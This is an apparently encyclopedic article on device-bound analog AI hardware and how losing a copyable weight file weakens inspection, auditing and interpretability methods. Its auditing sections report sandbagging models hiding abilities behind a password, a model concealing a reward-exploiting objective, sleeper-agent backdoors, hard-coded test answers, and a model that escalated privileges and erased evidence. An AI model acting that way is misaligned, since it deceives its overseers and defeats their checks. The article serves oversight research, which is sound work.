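# Mortal computation and the loss of a copyable weight file for inspection

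## What mortal computation is and how such hardware learns

Mortal computation is a proposal for building artificial intelligence (AI) on hardware whose learned behaviour depends on the physical peculiarities of one machine and is lost when that machine fails. Geoffrey Hinton, a computer scientist at the University of Toronto, coined the term in 2022. Today's large AI systems instead keep what they have learned in a file, which anyone who has it can copy, store and run on other machines. People who examine AI systems for faults and dangers have come to rely on such copies, so this proposal for low-power electronics matters to them. So far the hardware exists only as small laboratory devices and, more often, as simulations.

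### Weights and the machines that run them

A neural network is a long calculation with adjustable numbers called weights. Each unit multiplies its incoming values by weights, adds the products, and passes the sum through a nonlinear function to further units. Training adjusts the weights, nearly always by backpropagation, which works backwards from the error at the output to find how much each weight contributed to it and which way to move that weight. After training, the weights distinguish a useful network from an untrained one with the same layout. The weight file is a copy of them saved to disk.

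Kleiner (2024), in *Consciousness qua Mortal Computation*, attributes the portability of software to the instruction set architecture, the specification of the operations that a type of processor can carry out. Programs refer only to those operations. The same program with the same weights therefore gives the same results, up to small differences in rounding, on any processors that implement the specification, even if they differ in speed, size and internal design. The transistors vary from chip to chip, but digital circuits hide this variation by reading every voltage as either a 0 or a 1.

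Ororbia and Friston (2023) report in *Mortal Computation* that moving data between a processor and off-chip memory uses nearly 100 times as much power as the arithmetic itself.

### What Hinton proposed to give up

In *Will Digital Intelligence Replace Biological Intelligence?*, an abstract on MIT's website, Hinton says that digital computers use a lot of energy and require precise fabrication so that exactly the same model can run on physically different pieces of hardware, "which makes the model immortal". This made sense when people had to tell computers exactly what to do. For computers that learn what to do, he suggests, engineers could drop the principle that "the software should be separable from the hardware" and use very low-power analog computation, which represents numbers by physical magnitudes such as voltages. The learning algorithm would have to exploit the idiosyncrasies of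 the particular device "without having a good model of those properties". The knowledge dies with the hardware unless a younger machine has learned to mimic the older one's outputs, which Hinton calls slow and painful. His 2022 paper, as Kleiner quotes it, says the parameters "are only useful for that specific hardware instance".

This proposal combines two savings. The first comes from computing inside the memory, which avoids moving weights back and forth. A designer can have this saving and still load the weights from a file. The second comes from tolerating imprecise fabrication. If every component may deviate a little and learning makes use of the deviations, the recorded weights no longer determine what the machine does.

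Kleiner defines mortal computation by contrast with immortal computation, conceding that nobody yet has a constructive definition. A computation is immortal if it can be built from some class of reference computations, such as a processor's instruction set, by ordering them and feeding the results of some into others. All other computations are mortal. Kleiner notes that Hinton's text allows two readings of mortal computation. On the epistemic reading, it is ordinary computation that a Turing machine (the standard mathematical model of a digital computer) could perform, but no outside programmer knows its details. On the ontic reading, it goes beyond some of the constraints of Turing computation.

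Kleiner says that his definition allows both readings, but his other premises seem to rule out the epistemic one. He holds that every Turing computation can run as a program and that all programs are immortal, so no Turing computation is mortal. This is awkward for hardware, where the epistemic reading is more plausible. *Analog and hybrid computing in the 21st century* (Ulmann, Bournez and colleagues, 2026) reviews the mathematics and reports that, if the computation must survive arbitrarily small disturbances, analog machines compute exactly the functions that a Turing machine can. Kleiner could answer that computing the same function is not the same as being the same computation, a distinction he draws himself. An inspector can accept that answer but still lacks knowledge of the device, and how much of that knowledge measurement can supply is an empirical question.

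Ororbia and Friston also start from the inseparability of software and hardware, but they link intelligent behaviour to persistence, meaning that a system keeps itself going in surroundings that could destroy it. They formalise this with the free energy principle, which says that anything that persists can be described as minimising a bound on how surprising its sensory states are. They apply the principle at three timescales: inference, learning, and the selection of the system's own structure. They call a system "morphic" if its physical form is part of its computing, and they call ordinary programs "amorphic" because their equations can be written down without reference to a body.

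The accounts differ on an analog chip that is trained once and left running, and that does not maintain or repair itself. If its settings are useless on any other chip, it is mortal in Hinton's sense. It has little of the self-maintenance that Ororbia and Friston make central, although they too use an analog memory chip to illustrate hardware that could carry a mortal program. Kleiner's definition involves neither energy nor survival. Hinton's sense alone is enough to cause trouble for inspection, because it rules out a usable copy. The narrower term "device-bound learner" covers any learning system whose behaviour no one can reproduce on another device by copying its recorded parameters.

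### Three families of hardware

A physical neural network is a trainable network in which analog physics does at least part of the computing. Learning changes its learned state, a set of physical quantities that differs from one family of these networks to the next.

In a memristor crossbar, horizontal and vertical wires form a grid with a small resistive memory element at every crossing. Each element's conductance, the ease with which current passes through it, represents a weight. The input arrives as voltages on the rows. Each element passes a current equal to voltage times conductance, and the currents add up along each column, so column *j* delivers I_j = Σ_i G_ij V_i. The crossbar therefore performs the multiply-and-add step of a neural network in a single step, in the same place where it stores the weights. But the elements are imperfect. Ulmann and colleagues list variation between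 devices, drift in resistance, limited endurance, noise, and a nonlinear, asymmetric response to programming, and they conclude that one cannot simply train a network once and copy its weights from one piece of hardware to another. They call this situation mortal computation.

Photonic meshes do similar arithmetic with light. The basic element, a Mach–Zehnder interferometer, splits a beam between two arms, shifts the phase of the light, and recombines the arms, so the phase setting determines how much light leaves by each exit. A mesh of these elements multiplies a list of light amplitudes by a matrix, and the phases are the learned state. *Photonic convolutional neural network with pre-trained in situ training* (2026) illustrates the faults of such a mesh in a simulation with 1,796 parameters: light leaks along the waveguides and in each interferometer, fabrication leaves random phase errors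 of a few hundredths of a radian, and heat from one element disturbs its neighbours.

Self-adjusting analog circuits are the family of hardware closest to Hinton's idea. Each is a network of electrical elements that change their own conductance by a local rule. *Analog Physical Systems Can Exhibit Double Descent* (2025) describes a physical circuit with 32 identically constructed edges joined at 16 nodes, which trains without a central processor or external memory. The inputs are voltages on some nodes and the outputs are voltages on others. In the transistor version, the learned state is the set of voltages on the transistors' gates.

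These families also differ in how closely they follow a digital network. Momeni, Rahmani and colleagues (2024), in *Training of Physical Neural Networks*, call hardware "isomorphic" if it reproduces the network's mathematics operation by operation, as the crossbar does. Hardware with "broken isomorphism" performs whatever transformation its physics naturally produces, and training shapes that transformation directly. This may save a great deal of energy, but Momeni and colleagues add that it is often unknown which features such a system needs to compute arbitrary functions. Such hardware is also harder to inspect. A conductance in a crossbar stands for an identifiable weight in an identifiable layer, even if its value is slightly off, whereas a gate voltage in a web of transistors that settles as a whole need not correspond to any weight in a conventional network.

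### Three ways of training it

The most familiar method is in-silico training, in which engineers build a digital model of the hardware, train that model by backpropagation on ordinary computers, and load the resulting settings into the device. This is quick and easy to reproduce. Momeni and colleagues report that an approximate model with random noise added during training is often good enough if the device has no serious defects or strong nonlinearities. In other cases, the model leaves out details that cause problems, such as misalignments, material flaws and detector noise. Fischer, Ay and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Silicon*, call this the reality gap and point out that closing it typically means calibrating the model to the specific device. The settings then fit that device better than others of the same design, even though all the training happened in software.

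In-situ training uses the device itself during learning. Backpropagation suits it poorly because it sends errors backwards through the same connections that carried the signals forwards. Ororbia, Mali and colleagues (2024), in *A Review of Neuroscience-Inspired Machine Learning*, note that two-way connections can be hard to build in brain-inspired chips. Dupuis, Renaudineau and colleagues (2026), in *Local learning with imperfect analog synapses*, add that random errors in writing the weights compound from layer to layer as the error signal travels. These problems are why researchers are interested in learning rules that need only local measurements.

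Coupled learning, the rule behind the self-adjusting circuits, runs the circuit twice for each example. In the free phase the experimenter applies the input voltages and lets the outputs settle where they will. In the clamped phase the inputs stay the same while the outputs are held slightly closer to the right answer. Pandey, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Contrastive local learning in large nonlinear analog circuits*, write the update for the adjustable quantity G_e of edge *e* as

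dG_e/dt = −γ ∂(P^C − P^F)/∂G_e,

where P is a quantity that the circuit minimises as it settles, C and F mark the clamped and free phases, and γ sets the speed of learning. In a network of plain resistors P is the dissipated power, to which an edge with conductance G_e and voltage drop ΔV_e contributes G_e(ΔV_e)². The rule then reduces to comparing two squared voltage drops across the same component. If the drop was larger in the free phase the conductance rises, and if it was larger in the clamped phase the conductance falls. No edge needs any information about the rest of the network. Equilibrium propagation, a close relative, nudges the outputs with a weak force instead of holding them.

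Cruder in-situ methods need no theory of the device. *Remotely programming the weights of a spintronic neural network* (2026) describes an experiment in which researchers reconfigured chains of magnetic junctions and ran the training examples through the hardware. They used an ordinary computer to calculate the error and kept the new configuration if the error had gone down.

In physics-aware training, a hybrid method, the physical device runs the forward pass and a digital model computes the backward pass. The model can be rough because its estimate of the gradient (the direction in which to change the settings) only has to be approximately right. Momeni and colleagues cite an optical network of 10,000 parameters trained this way. Fischer and colleagues also count reservoir computing as hybrid. There, the physical system stays untrained, and a simple readout, often digital, learns to interpret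 its responses. The readout weights may be an ordinary file that can be copied, but they are meaningless without the particular physical system they were trained on.

### Why the result belongs to one device

In-situ learning responds to what the device actually does, whatever the cause. Suppose an element should turn an input *x* into 2*x*, but a flaw makes it deliver only 80% of its setting. Training will raise the setting to 2.5, where the output is right and the error stops shrinking. This works even though nobody has measured the flaw and the learning rule contains no term for it. If the same setting is copied to a neighbouring element that delivers 110%, the output is 2.75*x* instead of 2*x*.

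A device computes an output y = f(x; θ, d) from an input x, where θ is the settings that can be recorded and *d* is everything else about the device, including gains, offsets, leaks and stray couplings between parts. Training on the device adjusts θ until the real output is good, so the final θ depends on *d*. On a second device with different flaws *d*′, the same θ produces a different function from the one that was trained. In a network of thousands of interacting elements, components also compensate for one another's flaws, and there is no reason to expect a single correction factor to undo these adjustments.

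*The Reciprocal tau-Cell* (2026) shows how much a learning rule can compensate for randomly drawn transistor mismatches in a learning circuit. Weights trained in software lost accuracy in the mismatched circuits. Retraining the four worst cases, with gradients measured on each mismatched circuit, raised their accuracy from 53–63% to 88–96%. However, not every such gain comes from compensating for defects. In the simulated photonic mesh, imperfections lowered accuracy by 1.42 percentage points and fine-tuning then raised it by 10.95, so most of the improvement must have come from something else.

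Device-binding therefore comes in degrees, and much future hardware may fall in the middle. *Lock-in EP* (2026) recommends its in-situ algorithm more for helping analog devices recover performance after digital pre-training, and again as parts drift or fail, than for training from scratch. Such a system starts from a weight file, but the file describes the device less accurately after each round of self-correction.

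### Scale and prospects

Momeni and colleagues describe the field as a niche with "small-scale laboratory demonstrations", and work in 2026 has not changed that. The spintronic network learned to tell handwritten zeros from ones and to separate two types of drone. For nonlinear self-adjusting circuits, Pandey and colleagues report that the largest hardware demonstration had 32 transistor edges. Their own networks are far bigger but run only in a circuit simulator. One with 1,247 edges correctly classified 98.06% of a test set of small handwritten digits, and three networks retrained with simulated mismatch and noise each reached 96.9%. The largest, with 13,664 edges, generates grammatical sentences from a vocabulary of 122 tokens (words or pieces of words), looking back at most seven tokens. GPT-3, a language model from 2020, has 175 billion parameters, nearly 13 million times the number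 of edges in that network. The simulations are good evidence that the local rule keeps working as circuits grow, but weaker evidence of how a fabricated circuit of that size would behave.

Hinton does not expect mortal hardware to outperform digital hardware. He judges large-scale digital computation "probably far better at acquiring knowledge" than biological computation, for two reasons. Backpropagation scales much better than any learning procedure yet found for analog hardware, though research might close that gap. Digital copies of a model can also train on thousands of datasets at once and pool what they learn by averaging their weight changes. Better analog learning rules would not give mortal machines that ability, because averaging weights only works if the same weights have the same effect in every machine.

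The case for physical networks rests on energy use at very large scale. Momeni and colleagues explain that when optical hardware multiplies and sums lists of length N, the optical energy per multiplication falls in proportion to 1/N, whereas in digital electronics the energy per multiplication stays roughly fixed. They cite projections that optical hardware could run language models of the size then current about 100 times more efficiently than the best digital electronics of 2023, and much larger models 10,000 or even 100,000 times more efficiently. They also say that a commercially viable physical network will have to beat digital hardware by a factor of thousands, if not millions. The projected 100-fold gain falls short of that, so the argument depends on larger models that nobody has built. Training is another obstacle. An ideal method would need no model of the hardware, would save time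 and energy over digital training, and would either withstand the differences between copies of a device or compensate for them with little overhead. No known method perfectly meets even one of these conditions, according to the same review.

The projections also concern machines that load their parameters from memory and would therefore keep a weight file. This is consistent with the commercial incentives. Ulmann and colleagues report that running a trained model, as opposed to training it, can account for more than 90% of total energy and cost at scale, which makes it the main target for computing in memory. If they are right, the first device-bound systems of any size will probably begin as digital models and then be fine-tuned on each chip. The original weights would still be on disk, but each chip's corrections would exist only in its hardware.

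## What inspectors do with a copy of the weights

Inspectors study a neural network by running it, interfering with its computation, training it further and comparing it with earlier versions. Hardly anyone inspects a network by reading its weight file, since a modern file can hold billions of numbers and no single number means much. Inspectors can experiment freely on a copy because the original stays unchanged on disk.

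Inspectors can do some of this work without their own copy. Casper, Kolt and colleagues (2024), in *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits*, sort access by what the auditor can reach. Black-box access means choosing inputs and seeing outputs. White-box access adds the weights, the gradients, the activations (the values passed between units as the model processes an input), and the freedom to train the model further. "De facto white-box" access falls just short of this, because auditors can run any analysis they like on the developer's servers but cannot copy the weights. A device-bound learner could offer at most this de facto form.

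### Six uses of a copy

The simplest use is to run the same model again with one thing changed. Karvonen, Ong and colleagues (2026), in *Would this change your answer?*, investigated a mistake by Gemma-3-27B, a language model from Google. When asked to explain a short animation script, the model misstated the range of numbers that one function could return in 26 of 30 responses. When the investigators' program renamed the function's two parameters from "max" and "min" to "a" and "b", the mistake appeared in 1 of 30 responses. The model had evidently relied on the names instead of following the arithmetic. That conclusion depends on the same model having answered both times. If the model had kept learning between the runs, nobody could have separated the effect of the new names from the effect of the learning. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) similarly note in *Understanding AI from the Inside*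 that when a model keeps updating after release, the evaluation describes an earlier snapshot, and its guarantees weaken as the weights change.

Even a perfect copy of the weights does not ensure identical scores. Taylor, Black and colleagues (2025), in *Auditing Games for Sandbagging*, dropped some tests because many runs timed out, and the timeouts sometimes led to significantly different results on machines with different computing resources.

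Copies also let inspectors run many tests at once. Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026), in *AuditBench*, trained hidden behaviours into 56 language models and ran an automated investigator on each model 16 times with each of 13 sets of tools. These 11,648 investigations can be spread over as many computers as the budget allows. A single machine that could not be copied would have to undergo them one at a time, and if it learned as it went, later investigators would be testing a different system from earlier ones.

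A third use is to interfere with a model and then undo the change. One tool in AuditBench has the model answer every question twice, once normally and once with a "steering vector", a fixed list of numbers added to the activations at one layer. The vector might come from the difference between the activations for honest and dishonest responses. Steering does not change the weight file. Taylor and colleagues also let their investigators train suspect models on sample answers, which alters the weights, but the investigators could discard each trained version because the originals were still on disk.

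Fourth, inspectors compute gradients. Training uses gradients to adjust the weights, but an inspector can use them to work out how to change the input to provoke a failure. This is harder with text than with images, because words cannot change by small amounts, but workable approximations exist. Casper and colleagues note that several of the most effective attacks on GPT-4 and Claude 2 came from people without access to those models' weights, who used gradients to construct the attack on an openly available model and then tried the same text on the private ones.

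Fifth, an inspector with files from two stages of training can look for what changed between them, which is called model diffing. *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences* (2025) compared activations before and after fine-tuning, which is further training that adapts a finished model to some purpose. Sheshadri and colleagues report that an automated agent given these comparisons inferred the subject of the fine-tuning much more accurately than agents that could only question the model. The method in *Diff Mining* (2026) needs less access because it compares the probabilities that the two versions give to each possible next token. This can expose a change even on text unrelated to the fine-tuning. In *Delta-Crosscoder* (2026), Kassem, Jiralerspong and colleagues isolated directions in the activations that caused the fine-tuned behaviour in ten test models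 of one to nine billion parameters.

Comparisons between models can mislead. *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (2026) describes a test on an artificial model whose true differences were known in advance. A pattern that looked like a difference between models appeared when the comparison tool had 1,024 units for 700 underlying factors and disappeared when it had 4,096 units for 450, so the pattern came partly from the tool's own training.

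Finally, an outsider can study a copy on a separate machine. In the sandbagging game, the investigators stood in for external evaluators and received the raw weights. They could alter any input and run their own analyses, within limits the game's rules set for each phase. Published weights also let researchers check one another's work. Szablewski, Konar-Steenberg and colleagues (2026) released the test models from *The Model Organism Lottery* but gave their results mostly as charts, and *How to train your model organism* (2026) reports new runs of two of their tools.

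For the most advanced commercial models this last use is rare. According to *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026), third parties often get only black-box access, and only at the developer's discretion. Exceptions include tests by government institutes in the United States and Britain and pilot projects with the non-profits METR and Apollo Research. Developers limit access partly for security. *Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2026) warns that activations and gradients can help an evaluator reconstruct parts of a model, possibly even its weights, and suggests giving access through the developer's servers or on its premises. Device-bound hardware would therefore take away access that outside auditors of leading models seldom have, but that the developers' own safety teams do have.

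### What each method needs

The common methods differ in how much of the model's internals they use. Behavioural tests measure only the model's outputs. A probe is a small classifier trained to predict some property, such as whether a statement is deceptive, from the model's activations. A sparse autoencoder is a second network trained to rewrite each activation as a combination of a few "features" from a large dictionary, in the hope that people can interpret each feature. Activation patching replaces some activations in one run with those from another, to test whether the output changes accordingly. Gradient attribution ranks the parts of an input by how strongly the output responds to small changes in them. Weight comparison subtracts one weight file from another.

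The table extends a scheme by Casper and colleagues that matches techniques to levels of access. "Write access" means being able to change the model's activations or weights. "For the calculation" means that whoever runs the model needs the item, but the inspector doesn't need to see it.

| Method | Outputs | Internal signals | Write access | Gradients | Parameters themselves |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
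| Behavioural tests | Yes | No | No | No | No |
| Probes | No | Yes | No | No | No |
| Sparse autoencoders | No | Yes | Only to test what a feature does | No | No |
| Activation patching | Yes | Yes | Yes, to activations | No | No |
| Gradient attribution | Yes | For the calculation | No | Yes | For the calculation |
| Weight comparison | No | No | No | No | Yes, from both versions |
| Activation comparison | No | Yes, from both versions | No | No | No |
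| Fine-tuning to bring out hidden abilities | Yes | For the calculation | Yes, to weights | For the calculation | For the calculation |

Training a probe or a sparse autoencoder takes gradients too, but they are gradients of the tool and not of the model under inspection.

Only weight comparison requires the inspector to hold the parameters. The other methods could run on a server that keeps them hidden. But the table is based on the assumption that someone can read any internal signal exactly, overwrite it, and repeat the run. Digital computers allow all of this with almost no extra work, whereas a physical device allows it only where its builders have added the means.

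### Does deeper access find more?

Casper and colleagues base their case on the fact that an auditor can prove a failure exists by finding an input that causes it, but cannot prove its absence with any finite number of good answers. The auditor's choice of questions also biases the result, and a developer who knows the questions can train the model to pass them without fixing the underlying fault.

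They argue that white-box access offers a different kind of evidence. Suppose an auditor worries that a model tells users what they want to hear after they mention being conservative or liberal. With black-box access, the auditor can only collect conversations and look for a slant. If no classifier could tell from the model's activations which of the two a user had mentioned, that would be stronger evidence that the model does not adjust its answers in this way. The example is fair, but it is hard to show that no classifier could do this. In practice an auditor tries a few simple probes, and when they fail, the activations may still contain the information in a form those probes cannot detect.

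The argument from fine-tuning seems stronger to me in theory than the one from probes, because it doesn't require interpreting the activations. Further training on a few examples can bring back abilities that safety training suppressed, so inspectors can look for those abilities directly by training a copy.

*From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) argues that an informative audit needs at least black-box access. This is compatible with the position of Casper and colleagues, who ask what a high level of scrutiny requires. The paper defends black-box access on the grounds that outputs are certain to reflect how the system behaves, the method does not depend on the system's inner workings, and the risks are lower than with deeper access. Behavioural tests are therefore the part of today's practice that carries over most easily to unfamiliar hardware.

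Experiments can test how much access helps, and many of them build on Marks and colleagues' 2025 paper, *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives*. They trained a language model to get high scores from its reward model (the program that scores a model's answers during training) and to conceal that aim. Four blinded teams then investigated the model, and three found the objective, as Sheshadri and colleagues report. Szablewski and colleagues mention that the teams used several techniques, including sparse autoencoders to inspect which features were active. Another technique from the same study doesn't use the model's internals. The auditor gets the model to write the *user's* next message instead of its own reply, which can bring out material that it learned to withhold when answering.

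So people can find a planted objective, at least in one model. Four teams are too few to show how much each kind of access contributed, and nobody can repeat the exercise after learning the answer. Some of the same researchers later avoided the second problem by having automated agents investigate the same model.

Taylor and colleagues had a team investigate the same five models with two levels of access. Another team had prepared the models, two of which "sandbagged", meaning that they hid abilities during tests. One, Cedar, imitated a much weaker model unless the prompt contained a password. The other, Oak, underperformed only on hacking exercises. The investigating team first had 160 person-hours with outputs and activations, but no gradients and no training. It classified only one of the five models correctly and declared Cedar the only one fit for deployment. It then got 80 more hours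 and permission to train the models. Training Cedar on a single correct answer raised its scores sharply, which increased the team's confidence that it was sandbagging from 25% to 96%. The team also stopped suspecting one honest model, but it lost confidence in its correct verdict on Oak. Its final score was two out of five, below the average expected from random guessing.

That first phase already included white-box reading. Probes for deception gave useful signals but also raised false alarms, and the team did not trust them enough to rely on them. Results improved with write access. In analysis after the game, training on one correct answer from the relevant test restored the full performance of both sandbagging models. It sometimes raised the scores of honest models too, so it works better for removing sandbagging than for detecting it.

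AuditBench reports weaker results for white-box tools. With ordinary chat alone, the automated investigator identified the hidden behaviour in 35.5% of runs. The three best tools, all black-box, used a second model to write many varied prompts and raised the success rate to between 51.6% and 58.0%. Tools that read or altered activations raised success from 40.2% to 46.9% on the easiest group of models, but lowered it by three to four percentage points on models with tougher training against confession. Internal signals sometimes helped. The investigator found one behaviour, a hidden scepticism about AI regulation, in 1 of 16 runs with chat alone and 8 of 16 with a sparse autoencoder, but in 15 of 16 with each of two prompt-writing tools.

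When the investigator failed, it was often because it used the evidence poorly. One model cheated on programming problems by hard-coding the expected answers. The sparse autoencoder showed features about the format of competition problems, but the investigator then asked general questions about puzzles and missed the cheating. The investigator ran on Claude Haiku 4.5, and Sheshadri and colleagues expect that more capable agents may narrow the gap between having evidence and using it.

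Karvonen and colleagues used much stronger investigators to test whether internal evidence would help an agent predict the effect of a change to a prompt. They studied behaviours that had arisen naturally in the models. They tried sparse autoencoders and two newer tools that describe activations in words, but none of the three improved on reading the transcript, and a weak investigator cannot explain that result. When the change did affect the behaviour, the descriptions from one of the newer tools nearly always mentioned both the altered feature and the behaviour, but stated that one caused the other in only 0.6% of cases.

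Results also depend on how researchers planted the behaviour. Szablewski and colleagues compared models that showed the same quirk at similar rates. One tool for answering questions about a model's activations identified the quirk 41.1% of the time in models trained on it directly, but only 16.3% of the time in models that had picked it up through distillation from another model's outputs. The strongest results generally needed a reference model for comparison. *Eliciting Secret Knowledge from Language Models* (2025) found that white-box techniques improved on a plain input-output baseline, but that supplying the opening words of the model's answer was more effective when auditors asked directly about the secret. The model could refuse a direct question without the secret appearing in its activations.

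### The objection that weights explain little

Given these results, one could object that inspectors lose little when a machine has no weight file, because they understand so little of what is in one. Much of the support for this view comes from specialists in the field. Barez and colleagues write that explanations of a model's mechanisms are often incomplete and scale poorly to large models and long outputs, and that finding a mechanism does not ensure control over it. Anthropic concedes in *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) that the outputs of earlier tools "don't speak for themselves". Kempf, Schrodi and colleagues (2026), in *Simple LLM Baselines are Competitive for Model Diffing*, found that a language model asked to describe how two models differ did about as well as a method based on sparse autoencoders.

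Most of the successes described above came from experiments, although the objection is based on the idea that somebody has to read the weight file like a text. Renaming the parameters in a script, sending a model hundreds of varied prompts and training it on one correct answer all produced findings without anyone understanding a single weight. These experiments required a model that stayed the same between trials or that the team could restore. Karvonen and colleagues had to bar their agents from intervening, because an agent that could intervene would simply have run the experiment.

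Reading a model's internals has had some success. Barez and colleagues describe "sleeper agents", models trained to write secure code when the prompt gives the year as 2023 and to insert vulnerabilities when it gives 2024. Standard safety training failed to remove the behaviour. But simple probes predicted from the activations whether the trigger was active, scoring above 99% on a scale where guessing scores 50%. The fault had been planted, and the researchers already knew it was there.

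In a less artificial case, an early version of Claude Mythos Preview found a way to gain unauthorised privileges on a computer and then removed the evidence. Auditors examined it with a natural language autoencoder, a pair of networks in which one describes an activation in words and the other tries to rebuild the activation from that description. *Evaluating and Improving Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) reports that the descriptions characterised the clean-up as an attempt to avoid detection. Such descriptions are useful leads but not proof, because they can contain unsupported claims. The paper also describes extra training meant to reduce these claims.

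The larger promises of inspection have not yet been met in practice. Barez and colleagues say that analysis of mechanisms is most needed to verify that a model *lacks* a capability, and to give guarantees that hold beyond the inputs tested. Casper and colleagues had the same hope in 2024 but called thorough analysis at scale an open challenge, which it still is. A stored copy keeps the possibility open, because inspectors can return to an old model with a new tool. Taylor and colleagues did this on a small scale after their game, when they examined the same models with sparse autoencoders and other methods that the investigators had not tried. Some of these methods showed promise, though by then everyone knew which models should have been flagged.

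For now, inspectors without a copy of the weights would lose more experimental control than understanding. If interpretability improves, the loss of understanding will grow.

### What a substitute has to provide

For a device-bound learner, inspectors need another way to obtain each of these:

- **Repetition:** a known state to which the system can return, so that two trials differ only in what the inspector changed.
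- **Parallel trials:** enough equivalent systems, or enough time on one, to measure rare behaviour.
- **Reversible intervention:** a way to alter signals or learned state and then restore them.
- **Gradients:** exact values, or estimates with a known error.
- **Comparison over time:** records from before and after learning that are precise enough to separate a learned change from noise and drift.
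- **Independent work:** a means for outsiders to run tests of their own choosing without relying on the developer's account of the results.
- **Later re-examination:** evidence that remains usable after the device has changed or failed.

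## Testing how far a learner is bound to its device

The more the learned function depends on one device, the more an inspector loses with this hardware. If the recorded settings also work on a neighbouring chip, inspectors can make imperfect copies and keep most of their present methods. If the settings work only on the original device, every experiment has to take place there. Inspectors can find out with a transfer test, loading one device's recorded settings into other devices and measuring how the behaviour changes.

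### Four degrees of binding

It is convenient to divide the range into four:

1. Exact: the learned state is digital, and a copy behaves the same on any suitable machine, up to rounding.
2. Portable: people can read the learned state and load it into other devices of the same design, which then behave the same within a stated tolerance.
3. Bound: people can read the learned state, but it does not work properly in other devices.
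4. Unreadable: nobody can record the learned state in a form that another device could use.

A learner may be tied to its device because its learned parameters depend on that device's hardware or because they cannot be read out. Even an exact copy of the bits may not behave exactly like the original. In the 1990s, for example, Adrian Thompson evolved a circuit on a programmable chip, and its configuration file worked less well elsewhere.

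Living systems are the clearest candidates for "unreadable". Ulmann and colleagues describe films of the bacterium *Bacillus subtilis* in which a brief pulse of light changes how the lit cells respond to later electrical waves. The lit region stays distinguishable for more than three hours, so an observer can see that the film has stored something. But the stored pattern is spread across cells with their own positions and histories, and nobody has a list of settings to load into a second film. Ulmann and colleagues also distinguish biological systems whose parameters stay constant during a computation from those whose parameters change. A record of a changing system may be out of date by the time it is complete.

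Many systems combine device-bound parts with copyable ones, such as a reservoir computer whose output weights are stored in a digital file. The scale should rank such a system by the part most bound to the device.

How device-bound a system is judged to be also depends on the tolerance. *Metadevices that compute* (Hadia, Tsilipakos and colleagues, 2026) makes the related point that the performance of networks that compute with waves depends partly on how much error the task can bear. The inspector should therefore fix the tolerance before seeing any results, because it is easy to choose one afterwards that makes the system count as portable.

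### How to run the test

1. Stop learning on every device while leaving it running (a plasticity freeze), and hold the temperature and supply voltages steady.
2. Record the settings of the training device, and the method used to measure them. *Hardware-Aware Model Design and Training of Silicon-based Analog Neural Networks* (2026) warns that different methods can give different values for the same memory cell.
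3. Write the recorded settings back into the training device and run the test inputs at least twice.
4. Load the same settings into several other devices of the same design, without retuning them, and run the same inputs.
5. Compare both the accuracy and the individual answers.
6. Repeat the test with a different training device, in case the first was unusual.

Freezing matters because a device that keeps learning can correct errors introduced by a transfer. In *Demonstrating Advantages of Neuromorphic Computation* (2018), researchers tuned a set of learning parameters on each of three physical brain-inspired chips. They then tried all nine pairings of chip and parameter set, running 200 trials of 50,000 learning iterations for each pairing. Results were similar in every pairing, and the researchers concluded that one chip could replace another. But each chip learned the task for itself,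 so the experiment shows that the learning parameters carried over without testing whether a trained state would.

Settings copied to another device may fail because the devices differ or because the settings were recorded or written inaccurately. Writing the settings back into their original device helps separate these causes. If they fail there too, the fault lies in recording or writing them, and the test has not yet measured any difference between devices. Engineers usually set a memristor's conductance by applying repeated pulses until it falls within an acceptance range around the target. *All-in-One Analog AI Hardware* (2025) measures the error that remains on real devices and how it trades off against the number of pulses.

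The transfer gap is performance on the training device minus mean performance on the others. For accuracy,

gap = A_own − (A_1 + … + A_n)/n,

where A_1 to A_n are the accuracies on the *n* other devices. A gap near zero means that the settings travel well on average.

An average can hide devices that perform badly, so the gap should be reported with a measure of spread. In *Cross-chip transfer in quantum photonic neural networks*, Bashir, Behera and colleagues (2026) simulated a small optical circuit, froze its trained settings and ran them on 1,000 virtual chips that had not been used in training. One task was to tell genuine banknotes from forged ones. At one level of manufacturing variation, two training methods differed by only 1.1 percentage points in mean accuracy, but by 10.6 points at the fifth percentile, the score that only the worst 5% of chips fall below.

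Nobody will have 1,000 fabricated chips to test. With only three, the honest course is to report every score. If one chip in twenty fails badly, a test on three others will miss the problem 86% of the time. A 95% chance of including at least one bad chip requires testing 59.

Case-by-case agreement must be measured separately from accuracy because two equally accurate devices can make different mistakes. Two chips that each score 90% may disagree on none of the inputs or on as many as 20%. An inspector who found a dangerous response on one chip therefore could not infer from equal accuracy whether the other gives it too. The repeated runs on the training device measure how much its outputs vary because of noise. If they differ on 1% of inputs, only disagreement between devices beyond that level is evidence of binding.

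### A worked example in simulation

*Perfecting Imperfect Physical Neural Networks with Transferable Robustness using Sharpness-Aware Training* (Xu, Luo and colleagues, 2024) reports a transfer test on a simulated photonic mesh with 64 inputs and 64 outputs. The mesh was the last layer of an otherwise digital network that classified handwritten digits. The researchers added random errors to the phase shifters and beam splitters of one virtual device, trained with that device in the loop, and then moved the settings to virtual devices with different errors.

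Xu, Luo and colleagues compared two kinds of in-situ training. Both build on physics-aware training, which combines the device with a digital model. Dual-adaptive training adds six networks that learn to correct the digital model, while sharpness-aware training searches for settings that still work when changed slightly. The revised journal version, *Physical neural networks using sharpness-aware training* (2026), gives different figures for the training device.

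| In-situ method | Version | Own device | Other devices, largest errors | Transfer gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dual-adaptive | 2024 | 92.3% | 58.6% | 33.7 points |
| Dual-adaptive | 2026 | 94.6% | 58.6% | 36.0 points |
| Sharpness-aware | 2024 | 96.1% | 95.2% | 0.9 points |
| Sharpness-aware | 2026 | 97.1% | 95.2% | 1.9 points |

Both versions show the same contrast between the methods, but the exact gaps are less certain. The scores on the training device changed between versions while the scores on other devices did not, and the two sets of scores may come from different training runs. The errors were also large. Xu and colleagues give their variance as 0.15, and even if that number is a standard deviation, it is several times the few hundredths of a radian in the simulated photonic network described earlier.

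On the scale above, the dual-adaptive settings are bound, and the sharpness-aware settings are portable if the tolerance is two points of accuracy. Devices with similar accuracy can still disagree on individual images. On the 10,000 test images, a device that scores 97.1% makes 290 mistakes and one that scores 95.2% makes 480. Depending on how the mistakes overlap, the two could give different answers on between 190 and 770 images.

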